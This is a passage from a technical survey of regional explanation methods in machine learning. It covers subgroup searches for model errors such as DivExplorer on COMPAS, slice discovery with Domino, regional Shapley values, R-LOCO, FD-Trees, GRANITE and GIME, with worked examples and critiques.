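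Using attributions as the target can also make the search miss a region where a feature has a constant slope. Using the slopes themselves avoids this problem. In the original artificial example, the Shapley value of x1 is 1.5·x1 when x3 is above 0 and −1.5·x1 otherwise. This value averages zero over the region "x3 above 0", just as it does over all the data, so the search would ignore that region, even though x1 has a constant slope of 3 there. It would instead return two corners of the data, one where x1 and x3 are both high and one where both are low. Using absolute Shapley values would be worse, because the search would then select extreme values of x1 and ignore x3.

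Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery*, use subgroup discovery to summarize a model's explanations, which is nearly the opposite of searching for exceptions. They trained a neural network on 170,000 software incident reports to choose which service should handle each incident. Engineers couldn't read a separate explanation for every prediction, so they looked for subgroups whose members can share one. In a toy example, this reduces seven explanations to three. For instance, weekend incidents whose reports don't contain the word "java" share an explanation based on the words "disk", "swap" and "full". The three subgroups partition the seven incidents, so none of them has to be exceptional.

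### DivExplorer and error rates

Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, search for subgroups with unusual error rates. Their tool, DivExplorer, calculates what they call divergence:

divergence = rate in the subgroup − rate in all the data

The rate can be the false positive rate, the false negative rate or another performance measure. Their main example compares the COMPAS scores of 6,172 defendants with whether each person reoffended within two years, so it concerns COMPAS itself, unlike the GADGET analysis, which used an imitation of it.

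COMPAS classified 8.8% of the defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk (the false positive rate) and 69.8% of those who did reoffend as low-risk (the false negative rate). Some subgroups had very different rates:

| Subgroup | Kind of error | Rate | Divergence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than 3 prior crimes | False positive | 30.8% | +22.0 |
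| African-American men with more than 3 prior crimes | False positive | 26.7% | +17.9 |
| African-American men | False positive | 15.0% | +6.2 |
| African-American men with no prior crimes | False positive | 9.7% | +0.9 |
| Caucasian defendants over 45 | False negative | 92.9% | +23.1 |

The search is based on frequent-pattern mining, a family of algorithms that find combinations of values that occur often in a table. Adding a condition can't make a subgroup larger, so once a rule falls below the minimum size, the search can discard all its extensions. Divergence can rise or fall with each added condition, so it can't be used to discard extensions in the same way, and DivExplorer measures every subgroup above the minimum size. With a minimum of 1% of the data, this took less than 20 seconds on five of the six datasets that Pastor and colleagues tried, and less than 150 seconds on the other.

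Complete coverage reveals what they call corrective conditions, which bring a divergent subgroup back towards the overall rate. A search that stops as soon as it finds a problem would miss them. For example, the divergence for African-American men drops from 6.2 points to 0.9 among those with no prior crimes.

Slice Finder, an older tool, stops adding conditions to a subgroup once the subgroup's error rate is high enough. Pastor and colleagues compared it with DivExplorer on 50,000 artificial instances with ten yes-or-no features, in which errors occurred only where the features a, b and c were all 0 or all 1. DivExplorer ranked these two subgroups first. With its default settings, Slice Finder stopped too early and returned six subgroups with two conditions each, such as "a = 0 and b = 0". It found the correct two after Pastor and colleagues raised its threshold, but an analyst with real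 data wouldn't know which threshold to use.

The researchers also tested whether DivExplorer's output helps people find the subgroups most affected by errors. They altered the training data to label every defendant over 45 with a misdemeanour charge as a reoffender, trained a neural network on it, and asked 35 computer science students to name the five most affected subgroups. Among the students who saw DivExplorer's output, 89% named the altered subgroup or one of its two conditions, compared with 37.5% of those who saw LIME explanations and 20% of those who saw only examples of correct and incorrect predictions. Most of those who saw Slice Finder's output named only one of the conditions. With 35 students in four groups, one student changes a group's figure by more than ten points, so only the large differences mean much.

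### How much each condition contributes

A rule with four conditions doesn't show which of them matter. Pastor and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the rule's divergence among its conditions. They add the conditions in every possible order, just as the usual method reveals features. Suppose condition A alone has a divergence of 5 points, condition B alone has 10, and the two together have 21. A contributes 5 if it comes first and 11 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 8. B contributes 10 or 16, so its share is 13.

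In the COMPAS subgroup with the highest false positive rate, having more than three prior crimes contributes most to the divergence from the overall rate, followed by being African-American. Being male contributes little. These shares describe how the error rate changes as the subgroup narrows, and don't show that COMPAS uses race. They can also mislead when conditions overlap, because two conditions that select the same people each get half the divergence that either would have alone.

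Pastor and colleagues extend the calculation to all subgroups, giving a "global divergence" that can find conditions that matter mainly in combination. In the artificial data, none of the conditions on a, b or c diverges by itself, but global divergence clearly identifies all three features. For COMPAS, being African-American has almost as high a global divergence as having more than three prior crimes.

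Redundant rules are a problem here too. The tool can drop a rule if removing one of its conditions barely changes the divergence. In a table of census incomes, ignoring differences of up to 5 points reduced 4,534 subgroups to 40.

### Where a model errs and how it behaves

A high error rate can identify a subgroup worth examining, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at its predictions there. A model can even have very different error rates in two subgroups while applying the same rule to every instance. For example, a tool might classify defendants as high-risk if they have more than three prior crimes and ignore everything else. Its false-positive rate would be 100% among defendants with more than three, since it labels all of them high-risk, and zero among the rest. DivExplorer would report a large divergence, even though one short rule describes the tool completely.

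A model can also behave differently on a subgroup without making more errors there. In the artificial case, the effect of x1 reverses at x3 = 0, but the network learned the slope of x1 about equally well on both sides. Its errors are therefore similar on the two sides, and a search for high error rates would find nothing.

Under Britton's definition, a subgroup with a high error rate can count as a regional explanation, since it has a short description and its members share something about the model's performance. But explaining the behaviour would also require examining the effects of the features within the subgroup. The errors may come from the data instead of the model, for example if many labels in the subgroup are wrong.

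### Images: slice discovery

All of these searches need columns to form rules from. An image has only pixels, and a rule such as "pixel 4,071 is brighter than 0.6" means nothing to a reader. Researchers have found that models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on chest drains, a treatment for the condition. Such a model tends to miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain yet. The records may not state who has a drain, and without that column a search cannot form a rule about drains.

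Slice discovery looks for groups like this, known as slices, in data without suitable columns. Earlier methods converted each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs near each other, and then looked for areas with many errors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, added a way to describe the slices in words. Domino has three steps:

1. **Embed.** Convert each image with a network such as CLIP, which was trained on images with captions and gives an image and a matching phrase similar embeddings.
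2. **Slice.** Fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups and estimates how likely each image is to belong to each group.
3. **Describe.** Compare the slice's average embedding with those of thousands of candidate phrases and choose the closest.

In the second step, the fit of an image to a group depends on

(group's share of the data) · (fit of embedding) · (fit of true label · fit of prediction)^γ

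When γ is zero, the method groups images only by similarity. A larger γ gives more weight to whether images have the same kind of error, such as a false positive. In the third step, Domino first subtracts the average embedding of the most common class in the slice, because otherwise the best phrase for a slice of bird photographs would often just be "bird".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known slice on which the model did badly. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The slices were rare in the training data, had many wrong labels or lacked a feature that usually accompanies the class, such as the drains. Domino identified the known slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

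Almost two thirds of the slices still went undetected, even though the researchers had arranged the data to contain them. The score also depends only on the ten inputs that best fit a discovered slice, so a method can score well without showing where the slice ends. But some misses may count unfairly against the method, because a trained model can have other weak slices that nobody labelled. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also used simulated predictions, with errors outside the known slice scattered at random.

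With simulated predictions, the share of the ten images that belonged to the slice was 9 points higher for CLIP than for BiT, an embedding trained without captions. With trained models, the two did equally well. Both did nearly 15 points better than the classifier's own internal representation, which earlier methods had often used. Their advantage over that representation was much smaller for slices like the missing drains, presumably because a classifier that relies on drains has to represent them.

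For photographs, Domino ranked the correct name or a synonym first among the phrases in 35% to 41% of the settings, depending on the kind of slice. It ranked the correct name in the top ten in 49% to 57%. Even a correct name has the same weakness as VINE's rules, since the phrase may also fit many images that are outside the slice and on which the model does well. One can check this by collecting new images that match the phrase and measuring the model's error rate on them.

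Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could create a false sense of security and recommend continuing to run standard evaluations on representative test data.

### Weaknesses of language models

For language models, the subgroup descriptions are usually topics or skills. *EvalTree* (2025) profiles a model's weaknesses with a tree of capabilities, so the same weakness can be described broadly or narrowly.

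How broadly a subgroup is defined can change the finding. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) breaks broad categories into individual concepts. One category where it found a weakness was the subtlety of literal and cultural translation. Within that category, the model was weak on references to ethnic groups and their cultural contexts, but not on references to French topics or culture. Describing the model as weak on the whole category would have been wrong for part of it, just as a global average is wrong for some subgroups.

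The method identified all 43 weaknesses that an earlier tool, AutoDetect, had found, and 73 more in AutoDetect's categories. These included basic mathematical operations and scientific notation. The agreement is encouraging, but a method that flags more categories will tend to include more of another tool's findings. A separate test with new questions is needed to tell whether the 73 are real weaknesses or false alarms.

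*Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* (2025) searches for questions that a model answers well in English but fails in another language, and uses the resulting pairs to evaluate ten models. This comparison is more informative than one with the overall average, and comes closer to explaining the errors, because it changes only one thing about the input. Since the question is the same, its difficulty can't explain the gap, though a poor translation could. Weaknesses were harder to find in languages that resemble English in structure, because the models perform almost as well in them.

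### False discoveries

Searching thousands of subgroups will turn up some that look exceptional by chance. If a model has a true error rate of 10% everywhere and is tested on 1,000 separate groups of 100 instances, the observed rates will vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the worst observed rate will be about 20%. Someone who saw only that group would conclude that the model makes errors twice as often there.

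DivExplorer tests the significance of each subgroup separately. It estimates the subgroup's rate as

(k₊ + 1) / (k₊ + k₋ + 2)

where k₊ and k₋ are the numbers of instances with and without the error in question. It then divides the difference between this rate and the overall one by the uncertainty of the two estimates. The result, t, is 7.1 for the COMPAS subgroup with the highest false positive rate. Working backwards from this value, only about 230 of the roughly 800 people in the subgroup can have been non-reoffenders. A minimum size for the subgroup is therefore not a minimum for the number of instances on which its rate depends.

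In a single test, analysts usually treat t above 2 as significant, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. Among the 4,534 subgroups in the census data, one would expect about 227 to pass this test even if the model's error rate were the same everywhere. Reducing the list to 40 afterwards doesn't help, because the search has already examined all 4,534.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 4,534 subgroups, t would have to exceed about 4.4, and for 100 subgroups about 3.5. The COMPAS subgroup passes with a t of 7.1. The corrective effect of having no prior crimes has a t of 2.8, so it would fail even if Pastor and colleagues had tried just 100 combinations. Bonferroni's correction is too strict when subgroups overlap heavily, as they do here, but the uncorrected test is far too lenient.

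Finer rules make the problem worse. Pastor and colleagues prove that dividing a subgroup into smaller parts always leaves at least one part that diverges at least as much as the whole, because the subgroup's rate is a weighted average of the rates of its parts. This is true even if the division is random.

Shuffling the target values among the instances and repeating the whole search gives a fairer threshold. The shuffled data contain the same values and allow the same rules, but any subgroup that stands out does so by chance. After 100 repetitions, one can compare the best score from the real data with the best score from each shuffle. This automatically accounts for the number of rules and their overlap, but requires running the search 100 more times.

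Another option, which takes less computation, is to search one half of the data and measure the few chosen subgroups again on the other half. This also corrects the size of the deviation, which the search exaggerates by picking the largest values. In the example with 1,000 groups, the worst group's error rate would fall from 20% to about 10%. But each half contains fewer instances, so small exceptions are harder to find. The descriptions in slice discovery need the same precaution, because the best of several thousand phrases will fit almost any group of images to some extent.

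## Feature importance computed within regions

Regions can also change the explanation of a single prediction. A Shapley value depends on the background data, the instances that supply values for the features not yet revealed. The background is usually the whole table, but restricting it to the region of the instance being explained excludes the outside information that Meng and colleagues object to.

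### Credit for a feature that plays no part

Suppose a model returns x1 when x3 is above 0 and x2 otherwise. The features are independent, x1 and x2 average zero, and x3 is equally likely to be positive or negative. For an instance with x1 = a, x2 = b and x3 above 0, the prediction is a, and changing b would not affect it.

To find the Shapley values, one needs the expected prediction for every set of revealed features:

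| Revealed features | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x1 | a/2 |
| x2 | b/2 |
| x3 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | (a + b)/2 |
| x1 and x3 | a |
| x2 and x3 | 0 |
| all three | a |

Revealing x2 adds b/2 if x3 is still unknown and nothing if x3 is known. Since x2 comes before x3 in half of the orders, its Shapley value is b/4. Revealing x1 adds a/2 if x3 is still unknown and a if x3 is known, so its Shapley value is the average, 3a/4. The remainder, (a − b)/4, goes to x3.

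If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the Shapley values are 0.15 for x1, 0.2 for x2 and −0.15 for x3. x2 has the largest score, although it is the one feature that has no influence on this prediction. If x1 and x2 are uniform between −1 and 1, x2 ranks above x1 in one in six instances.

If the background contains only instances from the region "x3 above 0", the model always returns x1, so x1 gets a score of a and the other two features get 0. x3 gets 0 because its sign never changes in the background. A reader therefore needs the region's rule as well as the scores to learn that x3 matters.

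### A requirement for local attributions

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) regard results like b/4 as a defect of Shapley values. They require a sound local attribution to give importance only to features that influence the model's output or depend statistically on features that do.

When the features are independent, Shapley values violate this requirement only if "influences" refers to the part of the model that applies to the instance, which is how Amoukou and Brunel use it. A feature that the model never uses anywhere has a Shapley value of zero in that case, because revealing it never changes the expected prediction.

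They prove a theorem for models that divide the feature space into boxes and apply a separate linear formula in each. When the features are independent, the Shapley value of a feature is a sum over all the boxes, including those that don't contain the instance. For two regions separated by a single feature, the credit for a feature that the model uses only in the other region is

½ · (other region's share of the data) · (coefficient there) · (value − mean)

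In the example this is ½ · ½ · 1 · b, or b/4. If the other region held only 2% of the data, x2 would receive b/100, so the problem arises mostly with large regions. Amoukou and Brunel argue that the result extends to neural networks with piecewise linear activations, but the borders in such networks are generally slanted, and the theorem covers only boxes.

The evidence on LIME comes from simulations rather than a theorem. The artificial instances that LIME generates around a real one can fall outside its region, and LIME gave non-zero scores to features that were inactive in that region. Halving the width of the neighbourhood also reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients in a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants.

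### How R-LOCO works

Amoukou and Brunel's alternative is R-LOCO (regional leave out covariates). It builds on LOCO, an established global measure that asks how much worse the predictions become if one trains the model again without a feature. For one instance with outcome y, the score of feature j is

Δj = [(y − prediction without feature j)² − (y − prediction with all features)²] / variance of y

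LOCO averages this over all instances. R-LOCO averages it within regions:

1. Train one model on all features and one more without each feature.
2. Compute the scores Δ1, Δ2 and so on for every instance.
3. Cluster the instances by these scores, so that the same features matter for all members of a cluster.
4. Average the scores within each cluster.
5. For a new instance, find the cluster whose members have the most similar feature values, and use its average scores as the explanation.

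Step 5 uses the feature values because the outcome of a new instance is unknown, so its scores can't be computed. (The published formula adds up the distances to a cluster's members, which would favour small clusters. Amoukou and Brunel presumably mean the average distance.)

In the example, let x1 and x2 be uniform between −1 and 1. Without dividing by the variance, the average scores are:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
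|---|---|---|---|
| All instances (LOCO) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| x3 above 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| x3 at most 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The three features appear equally important in the global scores. In the regional scores, the unused feature correctly gets zero. Unlike with the regional Shapley value, x3 gets some credit, because the model trained without x3 is fitted to both regions and predicts (x1 + x2)/2.

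That credit conflicts with a second theorem, under which R-LOCO's scores depend only on the formula in the instance's own region when the cluster lies within that region. Removing x3 increases the error by (x1 − x2)²/4, which depends on the other region's formula. The proof covers only features that don't define a border, so the theorem should be limited to those.

An inherited score is also less specific than a Shapley value. Every instance with x3 above 0 gets 1/3 for x1, whether its x1 is 0.01 or 0.9, and the score doesn't show whether x1 raised or lowered the prediction. LOCO can also underrate near-duplicate features. Removing either one barely increases the error because the retrained model can use the other, so both may score close to zero even if they matter a great deal together.

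### When the regions are invisible to R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel give a counterexample that amounts to a model returning x1 when x3 is above 0 and −x1 otherwise. If either feature is removed, the best prediction is 0, so both features score x1² in both regions. Squaring removes the only difference between the regions, so no clustering algorithm can recover it from the scores. The same happens in the artificial case from the first section, where changing the sign of x3 reverses the slope of x1 but leaves all the scores unchanged.

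They propose to fix this by clustering on the signed change in the prediction as well as the squared change. In the counterexample, the signed change is x1 in one region and −x1 in the other, and they conclude that a clustering algorithm could easily separate the regions. But if x1 takes both signs, an instance with x1 = 0.5 in one region has the same scores as an instance with x1 = −0.5 in the other. Clustering the slopes of ICE curves, as VINE does, would separate the regions.

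### The simulations

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three artificial models with independent features, each repeated 50 times. The simplest returns x1 + x2 when x6 is at most 0 and x3 + x4 otherwise. The second adds squares and square roots, and the third uses products of features and has four regions. For each instance, they counted how many of the k active features appeared among a method's k highest scores, leaving out the features that define the regions.

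| Method | Sums | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering on feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The clustering is clearly the weak point in the hardest case, since using the true regions raises the result from 67% to 94%. The number of clusters mattered less. With k-means and 2 to 20 clusters, R-LOCO stayed between 96% and 98% on the simplest model and between 57% and 64% on the hardest.

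The 41% figure for Shapley values is puzzling. In the simplest model, the exact Shapley value is ¾ of the feature's value for an active feature and ¼ for an inactive one. Active features should therefore fill about 80% of the top two places, still worse than R-LOCO but far better than 41%. The scoring may differ from the published description.

The comparison also changes two things at once, the kind of score and the averaging over regions. The simulated outcomes contain no noise, so if the models in step 1 were accurate, an instance's own LOCO scores would be zero for every inactive feature even before averaging. In this test, the advantage over Shapley values therefore comes largely from LOCO itself, while the regions mainly smooth out estimation errors and make it possible to explain new instances.

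A test on real data gave a similar result. Amoukou and Brunel trained boosted trees on a diabetes table and on California house prices, replaced the highest-ranked features with zeros and measured how much the error grew. R-LOCO found the features that increased the error most on the diabetes data, and the top three such features on the house prices. Clustering Shapley values and averaging them within clusters did no better than ordinary Shapley values on the diabetes data. However, the test favours rankings based on prediction error, which is what LOCO measures.

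R-LOCO is fast only after training. On the house-price data, training took 33.5 seconds and explaining the test instances then took 0.03 seconds. Shapley values took 20.7 seconds in total.

### A defence of the ordinary Shapley value

The experiments count any credit for an inactive feature as a mistake, but it is one only if the goal is to identify the features the model used for this instance. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary Shapley values add up to the difference between the instance's prediction and the average prediction over the background. With the whole table as background, they instead explain why this instance's prediction differs from the population average.

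In the example, half of the population has x3 at most 0, and the predictions for these members depend on x2. When the instance is compared with one of them, the member's features are changed one by one to those of the instance. Changing x2 affects the prediction if it happens before x3 is changed. The b/4 comes entirely from these comparisons.

These comparisons can be useful. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the prediction is 0.2 but would rise to 0.8 if x3 changed sign. The ordinary Shapley value of x3 is −0.15, which indicates that x3 lowers the prediction. The regional explanation assigns 0.2 to x1 and 0 to the other features, so it would not point someone who wants a higher prediction to x3.

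A restricted background can also hide an important effect. Suppose a lender's model subtracts 10 points from every woman's score, half of the applicants are women, and sex is independent of the other features. A woman's attribution for sex is −5 when she is compared with all applicants, but 0 when she is compared only with other women. A lender could therefore make its model look fair by choosing the background.

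One can keep both kinds of information by reporting the effect of belonging to the region separately:

prediction − overall average = (region's average − overall average) + sum of the regional Shapley values

In the lending example, the bracket is −5, and the regional values explain how the woman differs from other women. This doesn't help with the earlier example, because both regions average 0, so a reader would also need the explanation for the other region.

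### The disagreement problem

Shapley values also conflict with other methods. Of the participants interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had encountered contradictory explanations in their daily work. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) reported that methods differ in how they represent the non-additive parts of a model.

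Laberge and colleagues work out why this is so for three common methods: PD curves, Shapley values and permutation importance. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the instances and measures how much worse the predictions become. All three include a feature's main effect but treat its interactions differently. The table applies them to the instance with x1 = a, x2 = b and x3 above 0, using the whole dataset as background.

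| Method | Share of each interaction | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | none | a/2 | b/2 | 0 |
| Shapley values | an equal part for each feature involved | 3a/4 | b/4 | (a − b)/4 |
| Permutation | all of it | a | 0 | (a − b)/2 |

The conflict remains when one squares the attributions and averages them over the data to get global importance scores. If x1 and x2 are uniform, PD gives x3 no importance, Shapley values give it 40% of the importance of x1, and permutation gives it the same importance as x1. The conflict can be just as large on real data. For a random forest trained on the bike data, permutation importance ranked the working-day feature second, Shapley values ranked it fourth, and PD gave it no importance.

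If the model is additive, it has no interactions for the three methods to treat differently, so they agree exactly. Any disagreement between them is therefore evidence of interactions. Laberge and colleagues argue that one should trust these explanations only where the methods agree. For a model of a bank's marketing calls, for example, they suggest not explaining the regions where PD and Shapley values still differ.

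But agreement between methods is a limited standard. In the lending example, all three methods would give sex a score of 0 among women, and a reader who saw only those scores would be misled.

### FD-Trees

To find regions where the methods agree, Laberge and colleagues grow what they call functional decomposition trees, or FD-Trees. Like GADGET, an FD-Tree splits the data step by step and produces one partition for all features. One of its objectives is the part of the model that an additive description leaves out:

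L = average over the region of [f(x) − constant − Σ hj(xj)]²

where hj is the main effect of feature j, computed with the region as background. In the x1-or-x2 example, the additive description is x1/2 + x2/2. It misses the prediction by half the difference between x1 and x2, so L is 1/6, half of the variance of the predictions. After a split at x3 = 0, L is zero on both sides. Laberge and colleagues use the same model, with the features renumbered and two irrelevant ones added, and their tree splits it at 0.02.

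Another objective is the squared difference between the PD and permutation attributions, summed over the features. This counts an interaction among three features three times, so it penalises complicated interactions more heavily. Laberge and colleagues prove that GADGET's loss for PD curves also measures a lack of additivity, so GADGET reduces these disagreements even though it was not designed to.

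Each objective requires the model's predictions for pairs of instances, with one feature's value taken from the first and the rest from the second. For 600 instances and ten features, that is 3.6 million predictions. The method computes them once, before growing the tree, and reuses them for every candidate split. Shapley values within the regions are needed only after the tree is complete, whereas GADGET's Shapley version recalculates them after every split.

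### How far disagreement falls

Laberge and colleagues trained 60 models, either random forests or boosted trees, on six public datasets and fitted nine FD-Trees to each. Before comparing the results, they had to deal with a flaw in the measure, the squared disagreement between methods. Halving all the attributions divides it by four, even though the methods agree no better. Predictions in a small region tend to lie close to their average, which makes the attributions small, so even trees with random splits reduced the disagreement.

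As a stricter check, they fitted ordinary CART trees to the models' predictions. CART groups instances with similar predictions, which directly shrinks the attributions. CART produced the smallest attributions, but FD-Trees reduced the disagreement significantly more than either CART or random trees, so smaller attributions can't be the only reason for the reduction.

The three objectives differed significantly in seven of twelve comparisons, and the PD–permutation objective performed best in all seven. This is partly expected, since that objective is itself one of the disagreements being measured.

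Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) generalise this approach in *GRANITE* and give figures for the bike data. They found the regions on training data and measured the disagreement on test data, repeating this five times with each of three types of model. The table shows the remaining disagreement as a range over the three models.

| Methods compared | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
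|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and PD | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Permutation importance and main effects only | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| PD with and without correlations | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Permutation importance with and without correlations | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

Three levels of splits allow up to eight regions, so the explanations become much more consistent but moderately longer. Some of the improvement in consistency would occur with any tree that creates smaller regions, for the reason Laberge and colleagues give.

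The bottom two rows show another cause of disagreement, correlation between features. Suppose x3 is either −1 or 1, x4 varies around x3, and the model returns x3 + 2·x4. A method that ignores the correlation gives the effect of x4 as 2·x4. A method that allows for it also adds the expected value of x3 given x4, because a high x4 makes x3 = 1 more likely. The two methods disagree even though the model is additive. They agree after a split on x3, because x3 is then constant within each region.

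GRANITE removes one cause of disagreement between methods at a time, and the regions it finds can differ depending on the cause. On the bike data, it split on working day and hour to remove interactions, but on hour and temperature to remove the effect of correlations. An analyst who wants all the methods to agree would need a finer partition that removes both.

### Grouping features or averaging methods instead

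Grouping features that interact is sometimes a better remedy for disagreement between explanations than splitting the data into regions. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad give each such group a single score and prove that only interactions between groups then cause disagreement.

Splitting the data into regions and grouping features suit different models. For f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2, splitting never removes the interaction completely, but grouping x1 with x2 works. The group's score is x1 + x2 + x1·x2, the score of x3 is x3, and all the methods give the same scores. In the x1-or-x2 example, x3 interacts with both other features, so all three end up in one group. That group's score is the whole prediction, which explains nothing, whereas a single split solves the problem.

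GRANITE lets the analyst accept interactions between two features and split only to remove those among three or more. Herbinger and colleagues try this on a model that returns x1 + 0.7·x1·x2 when x3 is at least 0, and −x1 + 0.7·x1·x4 otherwise. One split at x3 = 0 is enough, and the reader sees a curve and a two-feature plot for each region. Removing the two-feature interactions as well would have taken many more splits.

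A simpler approach is to average the conflicting explanations, giving more weight to the more robust methods, as Pirie proposes in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*. This produces a single answer but does not remove the cause of the disagreement. In the x1-or-x2 example, an equal average of the three methods gives x2 a score of b/4, the same undeserved credit that the Shapley value gives it.

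### Jumps at the border

Restricting the background to a region creates a new problem when the tree splits on a feature that is also being explained. Suppose x1 is uniform between −1 and 1 and adds its own value to the prediction, and the tree splits at x1 = 0 because of an interaction elsewhere in the model. The average of x1 is then −0.5 in the lower region and 0.5 in the upper one. Ignoring the interaction, x1 gets an attribution of 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 for an instance just below the border and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for one just above it.

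The attribution drops by 1 at the border, although this part of the prediction rises smoothly. If the feature were age, two applicants born a day apart could receive nearly the same prediction even though age counts in favour of one and against the other. Laberge and colleagues find such jumps in the bike data, where the tree splits on the hour, and warn against reading them as jumps in the model.

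Reporting each region's average removes the contradiction in this simple case. The lower region's average is 0.5 below the overall average and the upper region's is 0.5 above it, so the total for x1 is 0 on both sides of the border. With several features, the total is still correct, but the difference between the regions' averages can come from any feature that differs between them, and the sum does not show which.

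R-LOCO gives every member of a cluster the same scores, so its explanations jump at the border between clusters, even when the border is on another feature. This is right for the x1-or-x2 model, which switches abruptly from one feature to the other. But if a feature's importance changes gradually, R-LOCO turns the change into steps, and two almost identical instances on either side of a border can receive quite different explanations.

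## Simple models fitted to each region

A curve or an importance score describes one feature at a time. Another way to explain a region is to fit a surrogate there, which is a small model, such as a linear formula or a short decision tree, that imitates the complex model. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the complex model's predictions, not the true outcomes. A reader can work out a prediction from a surrogate but not from a ranking of features.

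### Why groups and surrogates depend on each other

Anyone who fits several surrogates must decide which instances each one covers. The best surrogate for a group depends on its members, and the best group for an instance depends on which surrogate fits it. One can write both choices as a single cost to minimise:

cost = Σ [f(x) − g(x)]² + λ1 · (number of groups) + λ2 · (total length of their rules)

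Here f is the complex model and g is the surrogate of the group that contains x. The weights λ1 and λ2 determine how much fidelity the analyst will give up for fewer groups and shorter rules. If both are zero, a separate surrogate for every instance minimises the objective.

Trying every possible grouping is infeasible. One shortcut is to choose the groups before fitting the surrogates, but this can fail, as in the variant of the artificial case with a rare exception. There, the slope of x1 is +3 if x3 is above 0.8 and −3 otherwise, and the prediction also includes x3 itself. Two linear surrogates split at x3 = 0.8 reproduce the model exactly.

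Suppose the analyst instead runs k-means on the features with two clusters. All three features have the same spread, so k-means will cut one of them in half, chosen by chance. If it cuts x2, both clusters contain the same mixture of slopes, and both surrogates are −2.4·x1 + x3, the same as the best single surrogate for all the data.

The analyst could also estimate a slope for each instance first, then group the instances by clustering the slopes. This separates the two kinds of instance perfectly. But the analyst must still assign each new instance to a group, commonly the one with the nearest centre. The centres are at x3 = 0.9 and x3 = −0.1, so the border between the groups is at x3 = 0.4, and a fifth of all instances get a surrogate whose slope has the wrong sign.

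| Procedure | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One surrogate for all instances | 1.08 |
| Cluster first, cut at x2 = 0 | 1.08 |
| Cluster first, cut at x3 = 0 | 0.96 |
| Explain first, then use the nearest centre | 2.40 |
| Border and surrogates chosen together | 0 |

Explaining first does worse than using no groups. A tree fitted to the two clusters, as in VINE, would find the right border here, but only because a short rule happens to match the cluster. Some model-based trees avoid the problem by scoring each split on how well the surrogates on each side fit.

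### GIME: adjusting borders and surrogates in turn

Gao and colleagues solve the joint problem with a method called GIME (groupwise model-agnostic explanation). The analyst sets the number of groups, and each group gets a linear surrogate with only a few non-zero coefficients. GIME minimises

Σ (share of instance i in group k) · (error of surrogate k around instance i) + penalties for complicated surrogates and regions

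The error covers not only the instance but also artificial neighbours made by altering it slightly, as in LIME. GIME starts from k-means clusters and then alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the surrogates fixed and adjust the regions, so that each instance moves towards the surrogate that fits it best.
2. Hold the regions fixed and refit the surrogates.

A region in GIME is a direction in the feature space, with one weight per feature, and each instance belongs mostly to the region whose direction is closest to its own. Gao and colleagues prefer this to a bell-shaped distribution because many of the weights can be zero, which keeps the description short. Regions aren't defined by thresholds, so a label such as "American cars with large cylinders" summarises the largest weights and gives no minimum cylinder size.

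Using directions also limits where the borders can lie. In the published form of GIME, the border between two groups always passes through the origin, so GIME could separate instances at x3 = 0 in the example above, but not at 0.8 unless the data included a constant column.

Gao and colleagues compared GIME with both shortcuts. The complex model was a support vector machine for the three tabular datasets and the language model BERT for the three text datasets. The figures are root mean squared errors around new instances, so lower is better.

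| Data | Explain first | Cluster first | GIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel consumption of cars | 0.368 | 0.157 | 0.127 |
| Wine quality | 0.346 | 0.283 | 0.236 |
| Crime in communities | 0.515 | 0.288 | 0.240 |
| Film reviews | 0.307 | 0.349 | 0.271 |
| Subjective and objective sentences | 0.370 | 0.408 | 0.365 |
| News articles | 0.406 | 0.388 | 0.318 |

GIME beats both shortcuts in every comparison, although its lead on the sentences is tiny. Neither shortcut is reliably better than the other. Part of GIME's gain comes simply from having defined regions. The shortcuts have no rule for assigning new instances to groups, so Gao and colleagues tried three rules and kept whichever worked best on validation data. On the news articles, GIME's fidelity declined slowly beyond 15 groups, presumably because the extra surrogates fitted noise in the training data.

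They also asked five people to match new cars to an explanation and then predict which of four ranges the model's output would fall in. With GIME, people got 96% of the matches and 92% of the predictions right, compared with 84% and 76% when the groups came from clustering first. Each person saw five cars, so the difference in matches is three answers out of 25.

### E-Map: cutting boxes until the explanations agree

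Threshold rules are central to E-Map, which Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022), in *Equi-explanation Maps*, developed for models that choose between two classes. E-Map starts with a box that spans the range of every feature of interest and proceeds as follows:

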